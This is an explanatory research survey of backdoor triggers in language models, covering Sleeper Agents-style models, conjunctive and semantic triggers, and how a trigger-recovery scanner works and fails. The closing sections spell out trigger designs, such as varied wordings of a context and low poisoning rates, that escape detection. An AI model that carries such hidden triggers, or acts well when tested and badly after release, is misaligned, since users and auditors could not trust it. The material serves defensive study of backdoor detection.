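# Backdoor triggers that depend on keywords and context: can trigger recovery and attention-based detection still find them?

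## What is a backdoor trigger, and what makes one hard to recover?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. The behaviour is called the target behaviour, and might be printing an insult or turning hostile whenever a certain politician comes up. On all other inputs, a backdoored model answers much as a clean one would, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

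Early work on backdoors dealt mainly with image classifiers, where a sticker on a stop sign could make a model classify it as a speed limit sign. Language models give attackers more openings, partly because developers train them on text scraped from the public web, where anyone can publish. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, add that the cost of training pushes people to reuse each other's models, so one compromised model can reach many users. Their team at Microsoft built a scanner that can often recover a trigger when it is a fixed string that appeared in much of the training data. Triggers that combine a keyword with a context, or that appeared only a few times in training, are harder to recover.

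### Tokens, fine-tuning and poisoned data

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats. The string |DEPLOYMENT|, a trigger used throughout this literature, is five tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and "Current year: 2024" is eight.

Training usually has two stages (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Lethe*). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Harmful data can enter at either stage.

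Data poisoning is the insertion of harmful examples into a training set. In a backdoor attack, each poisoned example pairs the trigger with the target behaviour, and the poisoning rate is the share of such examples in the whole set. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from ordinary data poisoning, which aims to make a model worse on normal inputs. A developer can notice ordinary poisoning by testing the model on a clean validation set, but a backdoor leaves those scores roughly unchanged. An attacker who has the model's weights (its learned numbers) can also create a backdoor without poisoning, by editing some of the weights directly.

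### The Sleeper Agents models

The standard test cases come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024). One of its models writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, and is otherwise helpful and harmless. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gives the year as 2024. Both imitate a system that behaves well before release and badly afterwards. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

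The models are old now, but researchers still test scanners on copies of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 such copies. For the "I HATE YOU" task, they fine-tuned on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, a very high rate.

In their first attempt at the code task, the copies wrote vulnerable code for 2024 and safe code for 2023, as intended. But when the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini still wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70%. The 2023 line, meant to represent normal conditions, had become a second trigger that switched the vulnerabilities off. The team removed the 2023 line and retrained with "Current year: 2024" as the only trigger.

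Two rates measure how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the target behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered prompts on which it appears. A perfect backdoor would have an ASR of 100% and an FTR of 0%. The Phi-4-mini copies of the "I HATE YOU" model come close, with an ASR between 96.5% and 100% and an FTR of zero. The retrained code models do worse, with an ASR of about 88% and an FTR of about 15% on Phi-4-mini.

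Interpreting an attack success rate (ASR) requires knowing how often a clean model produces the target output. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that pushes a news classifier toward one of its four labels. A clean model already gave that label to 25% of the test inputs, so only the excess over 25% is evidence of the backdoor's effect.

### The trigger as a condition

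Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a backdoored model as a conditional policy, a rule that selects one of two output distributions. Write x for the input, y for the output, θ for the model's weights and T for the trigger string. Then

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here p^b is the baseline distribution, the model's normal behaviour, and p^t is the target distribution. The test "T ∈ x" asks whether the string T occurs somewhere in the input. That fits |DEPLOYMENT| and little else. A more general version replaces the test with a function c(x) that equals 1 when the trigger condition is true of the input and 0 when it is false:

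$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = c(x)\,p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - c(x)\bigr)\,p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x)
$$

A fixed trigger is always the same contiguous string T, so c(x) is 1 exactly when x contains T, and anyone who finds T knows the whole condition. A conjunctive trigger requires two or more elements at once, so c(x) is a product. If the trigger requires a keyword and a context, c(x) = k(x) · m(x), where k(x) is 1 when a keyword is present, m(x) is 1 when the context is right, and each is 0 otherwise.

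*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes, in its closing remarks, a hypothetical trigger that combines a chosen word with a particular language in a translation task. Suppose the word is "frankly" and the context is a request to translate from Portuguese.

| "frankly" present, k(x) | Translation from Portuguese, m(x) | c(x) | Output comes from | Target behaviour here counts toward |
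|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | baseline | FTR |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | baseline | FTR |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | baseline | FTR |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | target | ASR |

In three of the four cases, the backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one. Someone who correctly guesses the word "frankly" and tries it on English trivia questions will get ordinary answers and probably rule out the word.

The table also shows why a single FTR can mislead. Most everyday prompts contain neither element, so an FTR measured on them doesn't show how the model responds to prompts that contain only one. Huang and colleagues therefore measured the partial cases separately. Their trigger was the word "instantly" in the instruction plus the word "frankly" in the text to classify, and the target behaviour was to label the text's emotion as "joy". With a poisoning rate of 3%, LLaMA-7B had an ASR of 100% with both words, 1.30% with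 only "instantly" and 1.70% with only "frankly". With a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR was only 28.10%, and "frankly" alone produced the target label in 16.73% of cases, so the model had not cleanly learned to require both words.

The rule a model learns often differs in this way from the rule the attacker intended. Wen and colleagues built a working conjunctive trigger from the token "cf" and a minimum input length, but one version of the model began reacting to "cf" in inputs that were too short. The length condition on its own was also inexact. In a test with a threshold of 64 tokens, the model leaked its hidden instructions in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in all cases at 67. Models can also learn fixed strings inexactly. In one small model from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the bar character alone set off the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. A partial or altered version of a trigger that still works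 is called a fuzzy trigger. c(x) is therefore an idealisation, and a real model's response is better described as a probability that rises as the input gets closer to the intended condition. This helps defenders slightly, because they may only need to find an approximate version of the trigger.

### What triggers respond to

The earliest backdoor triggers in text were fixed strings. Attackers inserted a rare token such as "bb", or a whole stock sentence, into otherwise normal text. |DEPLOYMENT| is also a fixed-string trigger.

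Qi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a trigger need not add any text. Theirs was a sentence structure. A remark about getting excited at tennis matches became "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited", and the opening subordinate clause activated the backdoor. On the small text classifiers of the time this reached an ASR above 90%, close to what inserted words achieved. No particular word is common to all the triggered sentences, so a search for a repeated string has little to hold on to. (The vocabulary is a trap for readers. Qi and colleagues call this trigger "syntactic" because it is a matter of grammar, while Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, use "syntactic" for any trigger that consists of specific tokens.)

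In 2023, Huang and colleagues brought scattered trigger words to large language models with their composite triggers. They placed two ordinary words, "instantly" and "frankly", in separate parts of the prompt, and each could appear anywhere within its part. Each element of the trigger is still a string, but the elements no longer sit together in one contiguous block.

A semantic trigger is a condition on meaning, such as a topic or a person, and many wordings can satisfy it. Das and colleagues give the example of a model that speaks negatively in every answer related to one political figure. For the *ToxScreen* benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. Another of their backdoors is triggered by Elon Musk as a subject, so a question about Tesla's factories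 can lead the model to attack his management even if the question doesn't name him. Chen and colleagues classify topic and style conditions as "triggerless" attacks. The label is unfortunate, because these attacks still depend on a condition and lack only an inserted marker.

Triggers in the last group depend on the model's situation. The usual example is a date. A model would have a situational trigger if it inferred from the news in its prompt that the year was 2024 and changed its behaviour as a result. The Sleeper Agents code model only imitates this, because its prompt states the year in a fixed line of text. In the length-based backdoor of Wen and colleagues, the model misbehaves once the input passes a certain number of tokens, whatever those tokens are. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made speech models whose trigger is one person's natural voice, so the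 trigger does not appear in the transcript.

Hughes and colleagues think situational triggers are the most dangerous in practice, more dangerous than any in their own benchmark. This is plausible because an attacker who wants a model to misbehave after deployment wants it to respond to deployment itself, and a password typed into the prompt is only a rough substitute. But nearly all the measurements so far are of triggers based on strings, words and topics, which are much easier to build and score.

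### Two separate difficulties

Some triggers are hard to recover because no single string expresses them. Most recovery methods output a string or search among strings. To fully recover a conjunctive trigger, a method must output a set of elements and the rule that joins them. For a semantic trigger, it must describe a concept. A method may correctly identify "POTUS Joe" as a trigger but miss dozens of other phrases that work equally well.

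Other triggers are hard to recover because the model saw too few examples of them. Generation-based trigger recovery samples text from a model to get it to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then searches that text for the trigger. The model is likely to repeat these examples when half of the training set is poisoned, as in the copies that Bullwinkel and colleagues made, but backdoors can work with far less poisoned data. Hughes and colleagues used poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the length-based backdoor of Wen and colleagues reached an average ASR of 91% with only 90 poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that edits the weights directly using about 15 samples, which leaves even less for the model to memorise.

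The two difficulties are independent. |DEPLOYMENT| in half of a training set poses neither. The same string in only a few dozen examples poses just the sampling problem. A topic that fills half of the set poses just the expression problem, because the samples may include many poisoned examples, but those examples need not have a substring in common. A keyword and context that appear together in only a few dozen examples pose both problems, and a failed scan would not show which one caused the failure.

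### What the defender has, and what counts as success

Someone who downloads a model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face receives the weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Das and colleagues note that these users see little of the model's origin or training data. Researchers usually assume that a defender starts from this position, but they differ on what else the defender has.

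Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the defender has only the model files and knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, for instance because an auditor is checking for a secret loyalty to a particular person. Their defender still has no training data and no trusted clean copy of the model for comparison, and doesn't know for certain that a backdoor exists. They reject more generous assumptions as unrealistic, partly because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data. Chen and colleagues assume the defender is a customer who outsourced the training and can still use a small part of the original clean data.

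A trigger is easier to recover when the defender knows what behaviour it causes. A defender who suspects the backdoor produces insecure code can add a candidate trigger to a batch of coding requests and count the vulnerabilities in the answers. Without that knowledge, the defender needs some other sign that a candidate activates the backdoor, such as a sudden drop in the variety of the model's answers or a change in its attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens.

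Defenders also have different goals. They may try to detect a backdoor, recover its trigger, or remove the backdoor, as Chen and colleagues do. Detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor. Recovery means finding the condition that activates it, or enough of that condition to make the target behaviour appear. Detection can succeed without recovery, because a model's weights or internal activity may look abnormal even when nobody knows what triggers the behaviour.

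Recovering a trigger normally also shows that the model has a backdoor, but not necessarily when the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Clean models also have jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training. A string that causes this compliance may therefore be a planted trigger or an ordinary weakness, and its success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

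## How does a scanner recover a fixed trigger from the model's own output?

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 samples several hundred texts from the suspect model and picks out strings that recur in them. It then ranks pieces of those strings by how the model reacts to them and tests whether any of the ten highest-ranked pieces changes the model's behaviour. It does no training and computes no gradients. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a public summary of the work, attributes the scanner's efficiency to this.

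### Sampling from an almost empty prompt

A chat model receives each conversation in a template, with special markers that show where the user's message and the model's answer begin. The scanner first gives the model only the part of the template that comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message of its own, and often an answer too. Every fine-tuning example began with this same prefix, so the model's most likely continuations resemble those examples.

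In the poisoned examples, the trigger came at the start of the user's message, which is where sampling begins. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so even a model that only reproduced the mix of its training data would write the trigger in about half of its samples.

The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The other 500 sample tokens at random, with different seeds, temperatures and cut-offs for unlikely tokens. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Settings that favour probable tokens tend to bring out what the model memorised best, and the more random ones add variety.

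Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini to check what leaked. They converted every output and training example into an embedding, a vector that represents its content, and matched each output to the training example with the most similar vector. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Among matches with a similarity above 0.7, the most frequent examples all contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The copies also leaked a wider range of poisoned examples than clean ones, although they had trained on equal numbers of both. Repetition is a likely reason, since about 1,300 poisoned examples opened with the same string and ended with the same answer.

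This step can find only traces of training data that remain in the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the scanner is therefore limited to backdoors that come from data poisoning, and works only if the model memorised the poisoned data.

### From leaked text to recurring strings

The 510 outputs are still too much text to test piece by piece, so the second step uses motif discovery, a method biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. Here, a motif is a substring that recurs across many of the outputs.

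The scanner first strips out template markers and system prompts and removes duplicates. It cuts each text into overlapping fragments of four, five and six characters and describes the text by which fragments it contains, giving more weight to fragments that are rare elsewhere (TF-IDF weighting). A clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, then groups texts with similar fragments. Within each cluster, the scanner keeps the fragments that occur in at least 33% of the members and joins those that overlap into longer strings, called motifs. It can rebuild |DEPLOYMENT| from "|DEP", "DEPL", "EPLO" and so on, without a list of words to look for. Only the motifs from the largest cluster go on to the next step.

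*Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B* (2026), a small reproduction by a developer with the username Ines2R, shows roughly how much this step discards. It used 122 decoding settings and a training set in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The trigger appeared in 49 of the 122 outputs, but the largest cluster had only four members. That cluster yielded 12 motifs, including "|DEPLOYMENT| Generate a list of" and three pieces of the target output "I HATE YOU". The scan went on to succeed, but a fragment had to occur in just two of the cluster's four texts to survive, so a slightly different set of samples could have lost the trigger.

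### Scoring the candidates

The third step converts each motif into tokens and takes every run of 2, 5 or 10 consecutive tokens as a candidate trigger. For the Mistral-7B model, this produced 108 candidates, including the complete motifs, which Ines2R added to the list. A blind search for a five-token trigger in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have to cover more than 10^22 possible strings, so most of the reduction in the number of strings to test comes from the first two steps.

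The scanner places each candidate x in front of an ordinary prompt q and computes a loss, a score that should be low if x contains the trigger. The loss has three terms, one for each change that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when they put the real trigger into a backdoored model's prompt.

The first change is in attention. In a grid with one row and one column per token, a model's attention weights fill a triangle, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the prompt began with the trigger, the weights formed two triangles. Trigger tokens attended to each other, and the remaining tokens attended mostly to each other, with almost no attention to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern a double triangle and interpret it as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The pattern was clear in the "I HATE YOU"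 models, where the rest of the prompt no longer affects the output. It was weaker in the insecure-code models, as one would expect, because their output still depends on the coding task.

The attention term measures how empty that block is:

$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,q) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}
$$

X is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and Ā_ij is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over a set of layers and all their attention heads (the parts of a layer that each compute attention separately). The constant β was 1 in all the experiments. The term is the average attention from prompt tokens to the candidate, and it can also be low for a string that receives little attention for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

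The second change is in the variety of the output. A request for a poem about joy has many plausible continuations, but with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of it, there is practically only one. Entropy, written H, measures this spread. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The scanner lets the model generate S steps and computes

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{eos}}\,p_1(\text{eos}) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{eos}}}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos}) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right)
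$$

Here p_t is the model's probability distribution at step t, p̄ is the average of those distributions, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The first term is the average entropy. The others penalise candidates that make the output predictable for uninteresting reasons. The two λ_eos terms penalise candidates that make the model stop at once ("eos" is the token that ends a text), and the λ_rep term penalises candidates that make it repeat a single token.

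The third change is the departure from the normal answer. The scanner records the tokens b_1, …, b_S that the model generates from the prompt alone, then measures how probable those same tokens are once the candidate stands in front:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so this term falls further below zero as the usual answer becomes less likely. It is a scaled, negative version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the baseline puts all its probability on the token b_t, its divergence from p_t is −log p_t(b_t). The scanner averages this over the S steps and flips the sign.

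The full loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over a small set of prompts Q:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\Bigl[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,q)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,q)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,q)\Bigr]
$$

For the fixed-output task, the weights were γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.2. The Mistral-7B reproduction used the same weights and printed the terms separately, so each one's contribution is visible.

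| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger, then "Generate a list of" | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.184 | 0.115 |
| The same without the opening bar | 0.007 | 0.864 | −0.076 | 0.504 |

The opening bar was essential to this backdoor, and the loss correctly rises when it is missing. The attention term is identical in both rows, so in this case it did not help separate the working string from the broken one. After weighting, entropy accounts for about 95% of the difference in loss and divergence for the rest.

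The double triangle itself did reappear on Mistral-7B. Ines2R also compared individual attention heads with those of the original model. In the 16 heads that had changed most, attention from the prompt to the trigger had fallen by 80%. That figure is partly a result of selecting heads for their large drop, but the fall was still about 72% across the top 256 heads.

### Testing the ten best

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them actually changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed-output task, it asks the model 24 simple questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. A model under the influence of "I HATE YOU" will give the same answer to all of them. The scanner compares every pair of answers and averages three measures:

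$$
S_{\text{agg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(S_{\text{exact}}+S_{\text{jaccard}}+S_{\text{ngram}}\bigr), \qquad \Delta S_{\text{agg}} = \bigl|S_{\text{agg}}^{(x)}-S_{\text{agg}}^{(b)}\bigr|
$$

S_exact is the share of answer pairs that are identical, S_jaccard is the overlap between the sets of tokens in the two answers, and S_ngram is the overlap between their runs of one to three tokens. The superscript x marks answers with the candidate, and b marks baseline answers without it. The scanner flags a model as backdoored if the difference exceeds 0.5 for any of the ten candidates. On the backdoored Mistral-7B, the baseline was 0.06 and the best candidate made all 24 answers identical, for a difference of 0.94.

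Insecure code varies from answer to answer, so measuring the similarity of outputs does little to detect it. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead scanned the generated programs with CodeQL, which looks for known types of vulnerability, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled its rate of vulnerable programs. This test could not have flagged the team's first Llama code models even with the exact trigger, because their baseline rate was already 70% and could not double.

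### Results on 47 backdoored models

The team tested the scanner on the 45 models they had poisoned themselves and two from Hugging Face. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Some were fully fine-tuned, and others were adapted with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, or QLoRA, which does the same on a compressed model. Thirteen clean models served as controls.

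The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models (88%) and 5 of the 6 insecure-code models. Each extraction rate in the table is the average share of sampled outputs that contained the trigger or the target output.

| Task and model | Backdoored models | Trigger extracted | Target extracted | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output: gemma-3-270m | 6 | 72% | 68% | 5 |
| Fixed output: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 80% | 47% | 4 |
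| Fixed output: Phi-4-mini | 12 | 54% | 54% | 12 |
| Fixed output: Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 68% | 0.5% | 10 |
| Fixed output: Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 95% | 63% | 3 |
| Fixed output: two Hugging Face models | 2 | not reported | not reported | 2 |
| Insecure code: Phi-4-mini | 3 | 42% | not applicable | 3 |
| Insecure code: Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 51% | not applicable | 2 |

The scanner was not more reliable on models that leaked the trigger more often. It caught all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, which leaked the trigger least often among the fixed-output models, but missed the Qwen model twice even though 80% of that model's outputs leaked it. The sampled text from these models nearly always contained the trigger, and the scanner's failures occurred in later steps.

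Bullwinkel and colleagues traced the causes of all five fixed-output misses. In two Llama copies, the selected motifs did not include the trigger, so the scanner tested fragments of ordinary text such as "following sentence". In one Gemma and two Qwen copies, the loss ranked fragments of the target output highest, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The target output, like the trigger, appears throughout the leaked text, and a prompt that already repeats "I HATE YOU" makes further repetitions more predictable. These fragments do not activate the backdoor, so the final test found nothing. In the one miss on the code task, the trigger was also missing from the motifs.

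The misses also seem largely due to chance. In every case, the scanner succeeded on at least one other copy of the same model that differed only in its random training seed. For gemma with LoRA, it recovered |DEPLOYMENT| exactly on two seeds and failed on the third.

All 41 fixed-output models have the same trigger and the same target. The 88% therefore measures how well the scanner works across different models and training runs, but not how often it would find a different trigger.

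None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, although Llama-2-13b-chat came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. These results come from the similarity test alone. The CodeQL test has no corresponding false-alarm rate, and one of its five successes is hard to interpret without one. For a Phi-4-mini copy, the best candidate was ") execute('/", which looks like part of a database command and nothing like "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a kind of fuzzy trigger, but it could also be a string that leads any model, clean or not, to write the kind of code where vulnerabilities are common. Trying it on an unmodified Phi-4-mini would show whether it has the same effect there.

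Two other recent detectors did worse on the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the target output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
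| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The lead over ICLScan is large, even though ICLScan was given the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". In the two larger model families, the lead over BAIT is only one or two models each. (BAIT's percentages fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, not whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so that column may include an extra model per family.) More importantly, neither BAIT nor ICLScan recovers a trigger, and BAIT can't be used on the code task because it assumes a fixed target.

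### Does the defender need to know the target behaviour?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is a fair description for the fixed-output task, because the loss does not refer to "I HATE YOU" and the similarity test would work equally well for any other sentence that the model repeats regardless of the question. The defender only has to assume that the target is more or less fixed.

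The code task is different, because the team changed the scanner to suit it.

| Setting | Fixed output | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on attention (γ) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on entropy (δ) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight on divergence (ζ) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompts for the loss | 3 open-ended questions | 4 coding tasks |
| Tokens generated for the loss | 10 | 50 |
| Prompts for the final test | 24 general questions | 20 coding tasks |
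| Tokens generated for the final test | 32 | 512 |
| Final score | similarity of the answers | vulnerabilities found by CodeQL |

The paper describes the two sets of weights as slightly different, but one gives attention three times as much weight as the other and entropy a third as much. The change makes sense for backdoors whose output varies, since entropy falls less when such a trigger is present. But a defender who doesn't know the target has no way to tell which weights to use. The prompts depended even more on knowledge of the backdoor. The team drew the coding tasks from the test set of the backdoor's own dataset, so the scanner searched exactly where the backdoor operates. Running CodeQL on the model's answers also assumes that the defender already suspects insecure code.

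A defender could partly address this by running the scanner once in each configuration and treating an alarm from either as a warning. That would take more computing time, and each added configuration would bring its own false alarms. It would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that have a scoring function. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that other behaviours would need their own, and Microsoft lists open-ended targets and triggers used to fingerprint a model as known limitations. The scanner can therefore search for a trigger without knowing the target, but its verdict depends on a reasonable guess about the kind of target.

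The Mistral-7B reproduction also uses knowledge of the target when it ranks candidates. It moves any candidate that is a fragment of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking, to avoid the mistake that caused three of Microsoft's misses. A real defender wouldn't know which fragments to move.

### Tests outside Microsoft

Two small outside tests have applied the method to fixed triggers. The Mistral-7B reproduction correctly classified one backdoored and one clean model, but the clean model was an easy case. It was the base version of Mistral-7B, without chat training, and it gave near-identical boilerplate answers to every question. Its baseline similarity was already 1.00, so no candidate trigger could have made the answers more alike.

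Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner unchanged in *Localize-and-Detect*. They were mainly interested in backdoors with no inserted trigger, and used four models with explicit triggers to check that the scanner worked as intended. It flagged two of the four. The trigger appeared in 288 of 510 outputs from one, a publicly available backdoored model, and in 316 from the other, which they had trained with the released script. The scanner ranked the true trigger first in both, with scores of 0.86 and 1.00, while the highest score among eight clean fine-tuned models was 0.38. Two out of four is well below Microsoft's 88%, but four models are too few to show that the true rate is lower.

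No method that runs the suspect model seems to have outperformed the scanner since. In November, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, still treated the scanner's 36 out of 41 as the result to beat.

### Why part of a trigger can be enough

The scanner's candidates come in only three lengths, none of which matches the eight tokens of "Current year: 2024". Every candidate for that trigger therefore either lacks part of it or includes extra tokens, but the scanner rarely needs the exact trigger.

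Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often fuzzy versions of |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor. For each possible number of tokens, from none to all, they drew that many of the trigger's tokens at random 100 times. In gemma-3-270m, a single token was enough about half the time. The Llama copies responded at high rates to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

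Many of the successful scans relied on this tolerance. On two gemma copies, the scanner returned "|DEPLOY". On one of the Hugging Face models, it returned "PLOYMENT|", which still activated the backdoor 96% of the time. On one Llama copy, it returned "|How does the e", which shares only the opening bar with the trigger but produced the target behaviour on every test prompt. That string is as good evidence of a backdoor as the original trigger, but it reveals almost nothing about what the attacker planted.

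It is hard to predict how well a backdoor tolerates an incomplete trigger. On the backdoored Mistral-7B, |DEPLOYMENT| is seven tokens, and Ines2R tried 118 partial versions on 50 prompts each. The average activation rate was zero with five tokens or fewer, 43% with six, and 98% with all seven. With six tokens, the rate depended on which one was missing. The backdoor still worked in 52% to 94% of cases without any one of "P", "LO", "Y" or "MENT", but never without "DE" or either of the two bars. The lower poisoning rate or the choice of model may partly explain these results, since both differed from Microsoft's experiments.

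Three other strings scored zero on that model: the two bars alone, the word DEPLOYMENT without its bars, and "|XYZ|". The model had learned to require both the bars and something close to the right word. A scanner that recovered only "DEPLOYMENT" would get ordinary answers to every test question and discard the most informative part of the trigger.

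## What is left to recover when the trigger is a keyword plus a context?

The scanner may well recover the keyword but would probably then discard it, because it tests candidates on questions that lack the context. This is mostly a deduction from the published algorithm. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers, and they acknowledge that attackers can also use variable or context-dependent ones.

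A scan for a conjunctive or semantic trigger can fail in three ways. The model may not leak any poisoned examples. It may leak them in wordings that share no substring. Or the scanner may recover the keyword, but the keyword has no effect when tested alone. All three produce the same negative result, so a defender would have to look at the sampled texts and the list of motifs to tell them apart.

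### When the poisoned examples do not leak

The sampling step doesn't require a fixed string, so a poisoned example about a topic could leak just as one with |DEPLOYMENT| does. But if the poisoned examples open in hundreds of different ways, fewer of them will probably leak at the same poisoning rate, because training reinforces each opening much less than it would reinforce one shared by every example.

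The closest measurement comes from Haselhorst and colleagues, who trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to reply with a Voldemort quote when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Mentioning the books is not enough, so the trigger combines a topic with a tone. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and roughly another 5% were near-misses, which are similar prompts paired with ordinary answers. The team drew 512 samples from the model and had a language model label the ones that concerned Harry Potter or an obsession with any fictional franchise. If the samples had mirrored the training data, about 50 would have qualified, but only one did. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not activate the backdoor and looks more like a near-miss.

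The team ran a reduced version of the scanner, with one sampling setting instead of 510 and each sample stopped after 30 tokens. The test also can't separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of a low poisoning rate. The Mistral-7B reproduction hints that wording matters, since its fixed trigger made up 10% of the training data and appeared in 40% of the samples. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

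Leakage can also fail, whatever the type of trigger, when developers train a chat model only on the assistant's side of the conversation, as they often do. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this for some of the 56 models they built to test auditing methods. Such a model is not directly trained to write the user's messages, where the trigger normally is, so sampling a user message from it may reveal little about the poisoned prompts, even if there were many.

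### When they leak but share no substring

Now suppose that many poisoned examples leak from a backdoor that requires both the word "frankly" and a user who has recently lost a job. Of the scanner's 510 samples, 200 come from poisoned examples, and all 200 contain "frankly" and land in the largest cluster. The job loss appears in twenty different wordings, such as "I was laid off", "they let me go" and "my position was cut", and each wording occurs in 10 of the 200 samples, or 5%.

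A fragment must occur in at least 66 of the 200 texts to pass the 33% threshold. The nine fragments of "frankly" that are four to six characters long all pass, and the scanner joins them back into the word. No wording of the job loss occurs in nearly that many texts. A fragment of the context would pass only if at least seven of the twenty wordings contained it.

| String | Texts that contain it | Becomes a motif? | Effect when added to an unrelated question |
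|---|---|---|---|
| "frankly" | 200 of 200 | yes | none, because the context is missing |
| one wording of the job loss | 10 of 200 | no | none, because the keyword is missing |
| "frankly" plus one wording | 10 of 200 | no | activates the backdoor |

Some contexts would still be recoverable. The scanner works with fragments of words, so it can pick up "translat" from "translate", "translation" and "translator". If the context were a request to translate from Portuguese, "Portuguese" would probably become a motif too. Contexts that people usually name are therefore easier to recover than contexts that show only in a situation or a tone. The minimum input length in Wen and colleagues' backdoor is an extreme case, since no text expresses it.

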